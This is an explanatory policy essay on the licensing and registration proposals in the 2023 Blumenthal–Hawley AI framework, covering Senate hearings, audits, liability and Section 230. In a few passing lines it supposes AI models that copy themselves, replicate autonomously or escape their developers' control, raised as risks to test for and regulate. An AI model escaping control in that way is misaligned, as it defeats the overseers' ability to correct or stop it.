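# The Licensing Body and Model Registration in the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley AI Framework

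## How two senators came to propose licenses for AI models

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act is a one-page statement of principles for a federal law on artificial intelligence. Senators Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, published it in September 2023. Its first item is a licensing regime run by a new, independent oversight body. The regime would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the trained software behind products such as ChatGPT) and companies whose models are used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition.

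In 2023, nobody in the United States needed a federal license to train or release an AI model. A chief executive raised the idea of requiring one in testimony, and a bipartisan Senate document included it less than four months later.

### License, registration, liability

A license is government permission that a person or company must hold before doing something. With a driver's license, for example, the state tests the applicant first, may refuse, may attach a condition such as wearing glasses, and can revoke the license later.

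Registration requires less than licensing. It is a duty to give an authority certain information, and by itself it requires no approval. For example, parents who register a birth supply a name, a date and a place, and the registrar records them.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. Someone who falls from a badly made ladder can sue the manufacturer, who needed no permit to sell it. Senator Lindsey Graham used the ladder example at a hearing in May 2023, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He added that ladder makers also have standards to meet, so lawmakers can combine liability with standards.

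A company that needs a license must wait for the regulator's approval, so a slow regulator can delay a harmless product. A company that only has to register can proceed once it has filed. Under liability alone, the company doesn't have to wait at all, but injured people must find a defendant, prove the harm and go through litigation.

### A framework and a bill

A Senate framework is a public statement of what one or more senators want a law to do. Any senator can publish one, and it binds nobody. A bill contains the text of the proposed law, including definitions, duties, penalties and dates. After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most never leave it. Passing a bill on the Senate floor takes a simple majority, but for most legislation 60 of the 100 senators must first agree to end debate. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in September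 2023, so an AI law needed the support of at least nine Republicans. The House would then have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it.

The Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023) covers proposals at three different stages: the AI framework, a "discussion draft" on college athletes (legislative text that senators circulate before introducing it), and a newly introduced bill to cap fees and interest on consumer loans at an annual rate of 36 percent. The AI framework is less specific than the loan bill and has no thresholds, penalties or deadlines.

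The framework also has no definitions, which take up much of the work of drafting. It refers to companies "deploying" AI without saying what counts as deployment. A July 2026 bill on advanced AI from the US House of Representatives (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception would matter a good deal to a company that gives an outside tester access to an unreleased model.

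### The two senators and the lesson of social media

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The subcommittee's remit includes online privacy, social media platforms and the effects of new technologies (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Both men had been state attorneys general, who sue companies on behalf of their states' residents. Blumenthal had held the job in Connecticut for 20 years. That background probably explains some of their shared interest in enforcement and impatience with unenforceable promises.

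They also agreed on what had gone wrong with social media. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what other people post on them, and then mostly left the industry alone for years. By the time harms to children and elections came to light, the platforms had become some of the largest companies in the world and Congress could not agree on new rules. Both senators argued that AI in 2023 was at the stage social media had once been at, and that Congress should act before the products and companies became established.

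The two senators emphasized different concerns. Blumenthal focused on timing. In May, he said Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to meet it on AI before the risks became real. Hawley focused on the power of large companies. In July, he pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta were behind both social media and AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). In September, he complained that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025).

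Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, resisted the comparison. He told the senators in May that a chatbot is a tool one user uses to produce text, and that although the text may then spread on social media, the tool is different and needs a different response. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, similarly distinguished reproducing content from generating it. The distinction matters because Section 230's shield covers content that others supply, and a chatbot's answer arguably comes from the company's own system.

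The analogy is a reasonably good argument for moving early and for keeping AI companies exposed to lawsuits, but a much weaker one for licenses. To support licensing, senators and witnesses cited other precedents, mainly nuclear power plants and new drugs.

### May 2023: Altman asks for a license

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023, according to Altman's written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that an open letter soon called for a six-month pause to give society time to consider the risks. The letter asked developers to hold off on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus, who had signed it, said it had about 27,000 signatures. Blumenthal wanted safeguards rather than a pause because he thought foreign competitors would not stop.

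The subcommittee held its first AI hearing on May 16. Blumenthal opened it with a recording in which software trained on his floor speeches imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. The witnesses were Altman; Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

Altman raised licensing in his opening statement and gave details when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. He proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also proposed safety standards based on concrete tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and mandatory audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

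Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change and could drop as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he said would be harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and models that could help create novel biological agents. He said startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold could work under different rules.

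Senator Mazie Hirono told Altman she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. He replied that he was thinking of licensing AI as it approached artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, and not the models of the day. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Four months later, however, the framework gave GPT-4 as its example of a model whose developer should have to register.

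Graham was the most enthusiastic senator at the hearing. He noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he wanted an agency that could do the same for AI and put a careless company out of business. Altman and Marcus agreed. Marcus had in mind a Cabinet-level organization and a review modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it to, say, 100 million people.

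Montgomery partly disagreed. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and she told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary. She conceded that some AI tools might need a license. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialized monitoring agency, she said she could.

Hawley and Blumenthal, who later proposed the framework, were harder to convince than Graham. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade, and Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is already powerful. Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run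 circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

### July 2023: Blumenthal settles on an agency

In the weeks before the second hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their first joint AI bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It followed Hawley's preferred approach by focusing on access to the courts.

That hearing took place on July 25, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but called them unspecific and unenforceable. He said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, which would also fund research into countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. His list of possible rules began with a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development.

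The three witnesses all wanted binding rules, but they did not all ask for a new agency:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the firmest. He said there was "no doubt" that the country would need one, because he expected AI to account for most of US economic output eventually and thought it absurd for such a technology to have no overall regulator.
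- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, called for licenses for people and organizations. The holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits. His closing recommendations came, as he put it, in addition to Russell's.
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for mandatory safety tests before release. He described himself as "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one ran them. What worried him was the calendar: he expected that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks.

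So Amodei is a witness for compulsory testing and speed, and only Russell made the case for a new agency in so many words.

Blumenthal also addressed Hawley's objection from May. He conceded that agencies often become captives of industry and said that private lawsuits are a good check on that. This argument made the two senators' positions compatible, because Blumenthal's regulator and Hawley's lawsuits could each serve partly as insurance against the other's failure. The framework they published six weeks later included both.

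### September 2023: the framework

The framework dates from Thursday, September 7. The senators described it in interviews that day, Kang (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*. *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), from the law firm Akin Gump's tracker, also uses that date, while Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, dates the announcement to September 8. The framework has five headings, which cover licensing by an independent oversight body, companies' legal responsibility for harm, national security and competition with other countries, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

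The subcommittee discussed the framework on September 12 with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal presented it as a blueprint for legislation, which he hoped to achieve by the end of the year. He said that he and Hawley had circulated it to attract comments and had "no pride of authorship." Smith endorsed the licensing proposal that afternoon.

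Another Senate subcommittee held an AI hearing on the same day, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums the next day (Miller, 2023, in *Transcript*).

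## What the framework says about the body, licenses and registration

The licensing proposal takes up five sentences of the one-page text published by Senator Blumenthal's office. They describe which companies would have to register, list the conditions for a license, and outline the oversight body that would run the system. None of them prohibits an unlicensed company from doing anything, and this omission causes much of the uncertainty about what Blumenthal and Hawley were proposing.

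### Who would have to register

A company would have to register with the oversight body if it develops "sophisticated general-purpose" models or models "used in high-risk situations." The framework gives GPT-4 as an example of the first and facial recognition as an example of the second.

The general-purpose trigger depends on the kind of model, so the developer of GPT-4 would have to register even if every customer used it only for harmless tasks. Under the high-risk trigger, which depends on how people use a model, even a small model that does one task can require registration if mistakes or abuse could seriously hurt someone.

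The senators defined neither "sophisticated" nor "high-risk." Two witnesses suggested tests for high risk on September 12, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted to cover applications that could make decisions affecting people's privacy, civil liberties, or children. William Dally of NVIDIA based his test on how much damage a mistake would do. He contrasted a model that determines a medical procedure with one that controls the temperature of a building, where an error might waste some power or leave people a little uncomfortable. Smith's test seems wider. It's less clear that Dally's would cover software that screens rental applications, which can violate civil rights without endangering anyone's life.

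Both triggers apply to companies "developing" models. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic model isn't developing it, so it apparently wouldn't have to register. Its duties would come from another part of the framework, under which companies deploying AI in high-risk or consequential situations would have to tell people when AI is making decisions about them and allow human review.

Blumenthal blurred this distinction two days after the hearing, when he told supporters in a campaign email, *A new framework for regulating AI* (Blumenthal, 2023), that companies should register "to use these powerful technologies." Taken literally, that includes the hospital. The email is weak evidence of what a bill would have contained, but it suggests that Blumenthal had not settled on registering only developers.

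### The four programs behind a license

A license would depend on the developer maintaining programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The senators did not describe these programs, though the hearings give some idea of what each might involve.

Risk management means working out in advance what could go wrong with a model, how likely and serious it would be, and what the company will do about it. According to *Oversight of AI* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, Smith's written testimony recommended building on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The senators named no standard, so a company could not tell from their text whether a ten-page policy would be enough.

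Pre-deployment testing means trying to make a model misbehave before its public release. At the July hearing, Blumenthal said Anthropic had worked for months with biosecurity experts to find out whether its model Claude 2 could help someone misuse biology, while another company, which he did not name, had basically used graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought fixed requirements might matter less than a process for replacing tests that prove unreliable.

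The framework includes neither qualifications nor a process of that kind. It also lacks a rule Amodei had asked for in July, that a model must pass its tests before release. The license would depend on having a testing program, so a company could meet that condition even if its model failed the tests.

Data governance covers where a model's training data came from, whether the company had the right to use it, and who can see it. As an example, Dally said in September that NVIDIA had trained its image generator, Picasso, on the Getty Images library instead of pictures scraped from the web, and that the people who supplied the pictures are paid when customers use Picasso. The framework's licensing paragraph does not require payment or consent, so a company might satisfy the data governance condition with good records and a secure server.

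Adverse incident reporting means telling someone when a model has caused harm or malfunctioned badly. In July, Blumenthal compared it to the accident and incident reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects. He said AI companies had no duty to report such events and no place to report them. All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement, and Amodei saw no difficult tradeoffs in it, though he did elsewhere in AI policy. Stuart Russell pointed out that forced recalls also depend on reporting, because a regulator has to know a product is faulty before it can recall it.

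The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the proposal, wanted the licensing body to consider more than the senators had listed. The additions in its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) include information security, meaning which parts of a model the developer plans to share, with whom, and how it keeps everyone else out. The group also wanted developers to submit analyses of specific dangerous abilities, such as writing malware, designing bioweapons and replicating autonomously. Information security is probably the most important omission from the senators' list, because someone who steals a licensed model isn't bound by the license conditions.

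### The oversight body

The senators wanted the body to be "independent" but did not explain from whom. In Washington the word usually describes an agency outside the cabinet departments, often one led by commissioners with fixed terms, but it could mean only that the body is independent of the AI companies. In July, Blumenthal said that Congress could call the body an administration or an office, and that its enforcement power and resources mattered more than its name.

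The framework uses firmer language about the staff, who "must" work under strong conflict-of-interest rules. These rules are meant to limit industry capture, which Hawley had worried about in May, and the revolving door, where officials move between the regulator and the companies and so have a reason to please a future employer. The framework doesn't include specific rules against either, such as a ban on owning AI shares or a waiting period before taking a job at a licensed company.

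Strict rules would also make hiring harder, because many of the people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for a company that builds one. Anna Lenhart, who once led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), but doubted that one body could have all the technical and legal knowledge needed to oversee AI in areas from self-driving cars to health care to housing.

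Smith partly answered this at the September hearing, saying that every agency that protects people's rights should learn to assess AI and that he did not want to move drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration to the new body. Blumenthal agreed and described an oversight entity that would adapt some of the existing agencies' rules and adopt new ones of its own. The licensing paragraph does not mention this power to make binding rules.

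Besides licensing, the body would monitor and report on technological developments and economic impacts, "such as effects on employment." It would have a duty to study the labor market but no power to act on its findings. Blumenthal told the September hearing that mass unemployment was his nightmare and that the framework did not deal with it directly. Still, giving the job to a licensing agency makes some sense, since it would learn about new models before most economists. The Center for AI Policy hoped that such reports would also lead to "smoke alarms" for AI, with government experts actively looking for new dangers.

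The body's remaining task, listed under the transparency heading, is to set up a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and systems (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023, plain-text copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies). The database would include significant adverse incidents and failures that cause harm.

Some registers hold less than this. The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems records the existence of a system and its provider, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, offered its work with the AI Incident Database, an existing catalog of harms, as a starting point for incident reporting.

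The senators did not explain how the public database relates to the information that companies would register. If the two are the same, the public could read test reports that are useful to a regulator but dangerous to publish, such as one that describes how to get a model's help with a pathogen. If they differ, somebody has to decide what to withhold, and companies would have a commercial reason to ask for a lot of secrecy.

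### Does a company register, or does it need permission?

The framework's heading refers to a "licensing regime," but the sentence that imposes a duty on companies only requires them to "register." The next sentence sets out "licensing requirements," one of which is to register information about models. Registration therefore means both enrolling a company and filing information about its models. The senators never explained how a registered company becomes a licensed one.

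On a permission reading, registration is the first step of an application. The company files, the body checks the four programs, and the company waits for a decision. On a conditions reading, a company gets its license just by registering, with no decision to wait for. It then has to maintain the four programs, and the body can take action if it doesn't.

Suppose a company has documented a testing program but doesn't carry it out. Under the permission reading, it can't release its model until the program is running, while under the conditions reading, the model may already have millions of users when the licensing body finds out.

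Most people who summarized the framework in 2023 assumed that it required permission:

- Crowell & Moring told clients that companies would have to register and "pursue a license."
- The Center for AI Policy wrote that they would have to "apply for and receive" one.
- News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023), a local television report from Connecticut, has Blumenthal himself saying that AI companies would have to apply.
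- WIRED went furthest and reported that the senators wanted to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to license holders.

Akin Gump, on the other hand, mentioned only a duty to register.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI licensing, cited the framework as an example of support for "approval regulation," in which a company can't legally market a product, and sometimes can't develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. This overstates the framework, which sets conditions on the company's programs but doesn't require anyone to find that a particular model is safe.

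The best textual evidence for the permission reading is the phrase "companies seeking licenses" in the sentence on audits. "Seeking" implies that a company would not get a license automatically by filing a form.

The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general law on how federal agencies operate, lists "registration" as a kind of license, alongside permits, certificates and any "other form of permission." A lawyer could therefore correctly describe a duty to register as licensing. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) defines licensing more strictly, as a system in which an activity is unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise. As written, the framework doesn't meet that definition, because it doesn't make anything unlawful for companies without a license.

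Blumenthal's remarks suggest that companies would need permission to release a model. In July, he spoke of a national body "doing licensing and registration," as if these were separate jobs. On September 12, he introduced the framework as "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development" and did not mention registration. When Smith compared the proposal to a driver's license and said a company could not make a model available until it had passed "through that gate," Blumenthal did not correct him. He then said the aim was to prevent harms "through a licensing regime focused on risk," and preventing harm generally requires a regulator to be able to stop a release.

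Hawley said less about it, but he seems to have understood the text the same way. When he pressed Smith about children using Microsoft's chatbot, Smith replied that this was why "you have a licensing obligation." Hawley objected that no such obligation existed yet. Smith explained that he meant the one in the framework, and Hawley answered, "Well, sure."

Both senators probably intended that a company would need permission to release a model. But the image of the gate was Smith's, and neither senator explicitly said at the September hearing that an unlicensed company would have to keep its model off the market. Blumenthal's email two days later left the same ambiguity, following the label "License requirements" with a duty to register.

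### What a bill would have had to add

Senator Jon Ossoff spent most of his time at the September hearing on the drafting problem. Congress would have to define in words exactly what it was regulating, he said, and he asked the witnesses how. Their answers cover some of the gaps in the framework but not all of them:

- **Threshold.** The senators did not explain how close to GPT-4 a model must come, or how to measure it. The Center for AI Policy wanted specific criteria in the bill and a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that forecast demand or detect fraud.
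- **Training or release.** Ossoff asked whether a company would need the license to train a model, to sell it or to deploy it. Smith said mostly to deploy it, though companies might also have to tell an authority when a training run begins and ends.
- **Company or model.** Smith also compared licensing to the FAA's certification of a new Boeing aircraft. A driver's license covers one person in many cars, while a certificate of that kind covers one design. If the AI license belongs to the company, a developer might release the successor to GPT-4 without asking again.
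- **Deployers.** Ossoff asked who would need the license if Microsoft put a GPT model into its Office software. Smith thought the model's developer would need one before offering it to Microsoft. The framework has no procedure for licensing a deployer, even in a high-risk field.
- **Refusal, duration and revocation.** The text has no grounds for turning a company down, no expiry date and no appeal. CSET argued that Congress would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it had in mind. Nor is there a procedure for withdrawing a license, although in *AI Model Registries* (2024) a way to take a product off the market is part of what makes a scheme a licensing scheme.
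- **Penalties.** The framework's liability section would let the body act against companies whose models cause harm. It has no penalty for failing to register, filing false information or operating without a license.
- **Appointments and money.** The text does not cover who would choose the body's leaders, how many people it would employ or who would pay for it. Companies' fees are one possibility and annual appropriations from Congress are another.

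Whether approval is required before training or before release affects the whole design of a licensing scheme. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring it at both points. Before training, the developer would need an authorization that specifies the model, a timeline, the expected growth in its abilities and the agreed security measures. During training, the regulator and the company would list requirements and plan experiments to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would issue a deployment card setting out the conditions of legal use.

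A license that applied only at release would not address theft during development or a company's internal use of an unapproved model. *Certified Safe* treats such internal use as one of the main enforcement problems. The bill that Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in 2025 did specify when developers had to comply. According to the advocacy group ARI, they could not deploy new models until they met the bill's requirements.

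The licensing paragraph also doesn't mention open-weight models, although both senators knew about the problems they pose. They had written to Meta about its model LLaMA, which had spread beyond its intended users. Blumenthal also told the July hearing about people who had turned the image generator Stable Diffusion into a tool for making sexual images without consent. Once other people have copies of a model, revoking the developer's license doesn't remove those copies. Dally pointed out that the parameters of even very large models fit on a big USB drive.

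Smith described a harder case, in which an academic builds an open-source model that does four things well, compared with perhaps 10,000 for GPT-4, and one of the four could help create a dangerous virus. Such a model might not be general-purpose. In that case, the framework would cover it only if someone classed it as high-risk, and it isn't obvious who would do that before the academic posted it online.

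### A company with a model like GPT-4

A company planning to train a chatbot model about as capable as GPT-4 would clearly have to register, because the senators used GPT-4 as their example. If the model were half as capable, the company couldn't tell from the framework whether it had to register.

The framework leaves unclear when a company must register. The duty applies to companies "developing" such models, which suggests registering before or during training. The company must also supply information about the model, but at that stage it has only a plan and some predictions. The text doesn't specify what to file or when to update it.

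The company then sets up its four programs, and the oversight body may audit it. After training, the testers find that the model sometimes gives useful help with a step in making a biological weapon. The company has met the testing condition, since it has a program and the program worked. A body with a true licensing power could presumably still refuse to let the company release the model, but the framework contains no standard for deciding how much help with a weapon is too much, or whether a filter that blocks most such answers would be enough.

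If the chatbot company adds a filter and gets its license, a bank might then adjust the model to evaluate loan applications. The bank would have to tell applicants about the AI and allow human review. It might also need to register if adjusting a model counts as developing one, but the senators did not address whether it does. If the chatbot company releases an improved version six months later, it is also unclear whether it needs a new license or only has to update its file.

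If something goes badly wrong, the company is to report it, and significant incidents also go in the public database. The framework sets out no further steps, such as a way to recall or modify an unsafe model. Amodei had warned in July that regulators would need that power, and that at least once a model would probably pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe.

### A company that sells facial recognition

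A second company sells software that compares faces in security footage with a police database. It trained the model itself, so it has to register regardless of the model's size.

The trigger refers to "situations," but the senators' example, facial recognition, is a technology. Read literally, the example covers both software used in police investigations and a version the same company might sell to unlock phones. A mistake in a police investigation can put an innocent person in jail, while a phone's owner usually just has to type a passcode. Under Dally's approach, the phone version would probably need less regulation or none.

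The trigger is harder to apply if the company did not train the model. Suppose it downloaded a general image model from a university and wrote only the software around it. The company may not be a developer. The university is one, and its model is now "used" in a high-risk situation, but the university may not know about the police contract. A developer could therefore have to register because of what someone else did with its model after release.

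Data governance would matter more for facial recognition than for most products. In September, Hawley said that Microsoft had released MS-Celeb, a database of 10 million faces, in 2016 without the consent of the people in it, and had taken it down about three years later. He said China had used it to train facial recognition systems. Smith said he was not familiar with that and offered to provide information. A data governance program ought to stop a company from publishing such a database, or at least make someone ask about consent first. The framework doesn't specify whether a vendor that had already trained a model on those faces would have to retrain it without them, or could keep the model and delete the pictures.

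The police department would not need a license under the framework's wording, though it might under Blumenthal's email. The human-review rule may not cover the department either, because the senators addressed that rule to "companies."

Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor at the September hearing, would have refused the product altogether. He told the senators that facial recognition was fundamentally dangerous and that they should at the very least ban biometric surveillance in public spaces. The framework lists no uses that a license can never cover, so a vendor that runs all four programs well would have a strong argument for getting a license.

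## How licenses were tied to audits, liability and export limits

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework only partly settles whether auditors could return after the facial recognition vendor got its license. It leaves open whether the license would help the vendor in a lawsuit or cover its sales abroad. The words "license" and "licensing" appear only under the framework's first heading, where the audit power also appears. The passages on liability and export controls are under separate headings and don't mention licenses.

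### Audits of "companies seeking licenses"

According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the oversight body would have the authority to audit "companies seeking licenses." WIRED instead wrote that a company that wanted a license would have to let "an independent third party" audit its models.

WIRED's version replaces a government auditor with an outside one. If the developer chooses and pays the outside firm, the firm has a reason to be lenient that a government auditor doesn't have. WIRED's version also has the auditor examine the model instead of the company. An auditor who examines only the company could find its testing records in order without ever trying the model.

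WIRED's description is closer to the independent audits that Sam Altman had requested in May. The framework's closest provision, under its transparency heading, would require developers to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. Those researchers could publish their findings, but they could not demand internal emails or hold up a license.

It's less clear whether the body could audit a company that already had its license. Read strictly, "seeking" covers only applicants. That would be odd, because a license depends on the developer maintaining its four programs, and without audits the body could hardly tell whether a company had stopped testing its models. The senators probably meant audits to continue. But an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and a company that wanted to refuse an audit would have a decent argument. Adding "or holding"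 after "seeking" would have settled the matter. An expiry date for licenses would also have helped, since a company that applies for renewal is seeking a license again.

The gap is wider under the looser reading of the licensing paragraph, in which companies get their licenses automatically by registering. A company would then be "seeking" a license only while it was filing the form, so the audit power would cover almost no one.

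### State attorneys general

Under the framework, the body should also cooperate with other enforcers, "including considering vesting concurrent enforcement authority in state Attorneys General." With concurrent authority, a state attorney general could bring a case under the federal AI law without waiting for the federal body to act. The federal law on children's online privacy already works roughly this way. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and states can also sue.

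If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to children in Ohio, the state's attorney general could sue the developer even if the oversight body was short of money or too friendly with the industry. Blumenthal told the September hearing that he and Hawley, as former attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for the enforcement powers of state attorneys general, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. He cited the Federal Election Commission as a cautionary example, saying it had often been "a lot less than fully effective" at enforcing campaign rules.

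Despite that affection, the senators asked only for consideration of the idea. As worded, the framework leaves that to the oversight body, although Congress normally gives state officials the power to enforce a federal statute.

The framework also didn't specify what the states would enforce. If they could enforce only the rules on harm, a state would sue after somebody got hurt. If they could also enforce the license conditions, an attorney general could decide that a company's testing program was inadequate after the federal body had accepted it. Texas, for example, could then sue a company that held a valid federal license for failing to meet the license's conditions.

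### Liability with or without a license

Under the second heading, AI companies would be liable when their models "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms." A cognizable harm is one that a court will accept as grounds for a claim, which might include losing a job offer because of a biased screening program.

Under the senators' framework, the oversight body could take action against companies, and injured people could sue them through private rights of action. Where existing laws didn't cover a new harm, Congress would make sure that victims and enforcers could take "companies and perpetrators" to court. "Perpetrators" would include users, such as a student who makes a fake nude image of a classmate. The senators also asked Congress to directly prohibit explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent, child sexual abuse material made with generative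 AI, and election interference. Those prohibitions would apply to everyone, licensed or not.

The rest of the liability passage refers to "A.I. companies" in general, so a small developer that never had to register could face the same lawsuit as OpenAI. Licensing and liability fall under separate headings, but the oversight body connects them because it would both grant licenses and pursue companies for harm.

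Licensing would also affect lawsuits, though the senators didn't mention this. The four programs would produce risk assessments, test results and incident reports, and a plaintiff's lawyer could ask a court to order the company to hand them over. These records could show that the company had known about a danger, which is often difficult to prove, but the risk of having to hand them over would also give the company a reason to write less down.

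The framework doesn't specify what effect the license itself would have in court. Congress could have chosen among at least three rules.

### One injury under three rules

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner misses a dose and asks a chatbot how much to take now. The chatbot tells him to take three times the safe amount. He is hospitalized with internal bleeding and sues the developer. The developer's tests had found occasional dosing errors, but it released the model anyway, with a warning to consult a doctor. The developer has a license and has maintained all four programs.

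- **The license is a defense.** The developer shows the court its license and its compliance records, and the case ends. No jury considers whether the warning was good enough. The man could still win if the developer had broken a condition, for example by hiding the test results from the oversight body. Otherwise he bears the cost of the regulator's mistake.
- **The license is a minimum standard.** The developer has proved only that it did the least the law required. The man can argue that a careful company, knowing about the errors, would have blocked questions about doses, and a jury decides. Driving works this way. A licensed driver who runs a red light still has to pay for the damage.
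- **The lack of a license proves negligence.** This rule doesn't help the man, because the developer has a license. He has to prove carelessness in the ordinary way.

If the developer never got a license, it would have no protection under the first rule, and the man would have an ordinary negligence case. Under the second, he could point out that the developer failed to meet the minimum requirement, but a jury might still find that it had been careful. Under the third, he would only have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the bleeding and what the injury cost him, not that the developer was careless. The developer would probably reply that the oversight body would have approved the same model with the same warning, so the missing license made no difference. Congress would have to decide whether courts should consider that argument.

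The second and third rules can operate together. A license would then never be enough to defeat a lawsuit, but operating without one would nearly decide the case against the company. Making a license a full defense would contradict the second rule and fit badly with the senators' own arguments. Blumenthal had defended private lawsuits as a check on agencies captured by industry, and under a full defense, a captured agency would give immunity to every company it licensed. Hawley told the Senate that December that AI companies should be liable "like any other company," with no special protection from the government. Still, companies would have an obvious reason to ask for the defense in return for accepting licensing, and the framework doesn't rule it out.

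### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

The senators were most specific about Section 230. They wanted Congress to clarify that it "does not apply to A.I." They had already introduced a bill on the subject, S. 1993, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, dates the bill's introduction to June 14, 2023, and gives deepfakes as an example of the harm it was meant to address.

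Hawley and Blumenthal's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) would stop an online service from using Section 230 as a defense against a civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The bill defines generative AI as a system that can produce new text, images, audio or other media from prompts or other data that a person provides. It would keep one part of Section 230, the protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

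The bill creates no new right to sue. A plaintiff would still need a claim under some other law, such as defamation or negligence, so the bill would have given plaintiffs less than the framework's private right of action or the federal right to sue that Hawley had proposed in May. But the framework's line on Section 230 is broader than the bill because it refers to all AI, which includes the software that ranks posts on a social network. Taken literally, it could remove immunity for much of what social media companies do.

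Even the bill's narrower wording worried many people, because the word "involves" is loose. If someone writes a false accusation and uses a social network's built-in AI tool to fix the grammar, the network has provided generative AI and might lose its protection for an accusation the user made up. The R Street Institute (2023) signed and published a coalition letter, dated December 11, 2023, warning that the bill "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation." The letter brought together groups that agree on very little else. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) noted that TechFreedom organized it and that the signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Americans for Prosperity and the tech industry group Chamber of Progress.

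Hawley tried to pass the bill two days later, on December 13. He asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, to take it out of the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican and the committee's ranking member, objected.

According to the Congressional Record (2023), Cruz first argued that the committee had not debated or amended the bill or heard testimony on it. He also said that the United States was in a race with China, and that investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over 14 times the figure for Chinese companies. He didn't want to risk that lead by "unleashing trial lawyers" on every technology company. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he preferred targeted changes, such as taking immunity away from companies when they censor speech. His model was a bill against online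 sex trafficking that had gone through committee, gained 70 Senate cosponsors and passed with two votes against.

Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once recommended simply letting people sue tech companies. Cruz said he was still open to that, in a "focused and targeted way."

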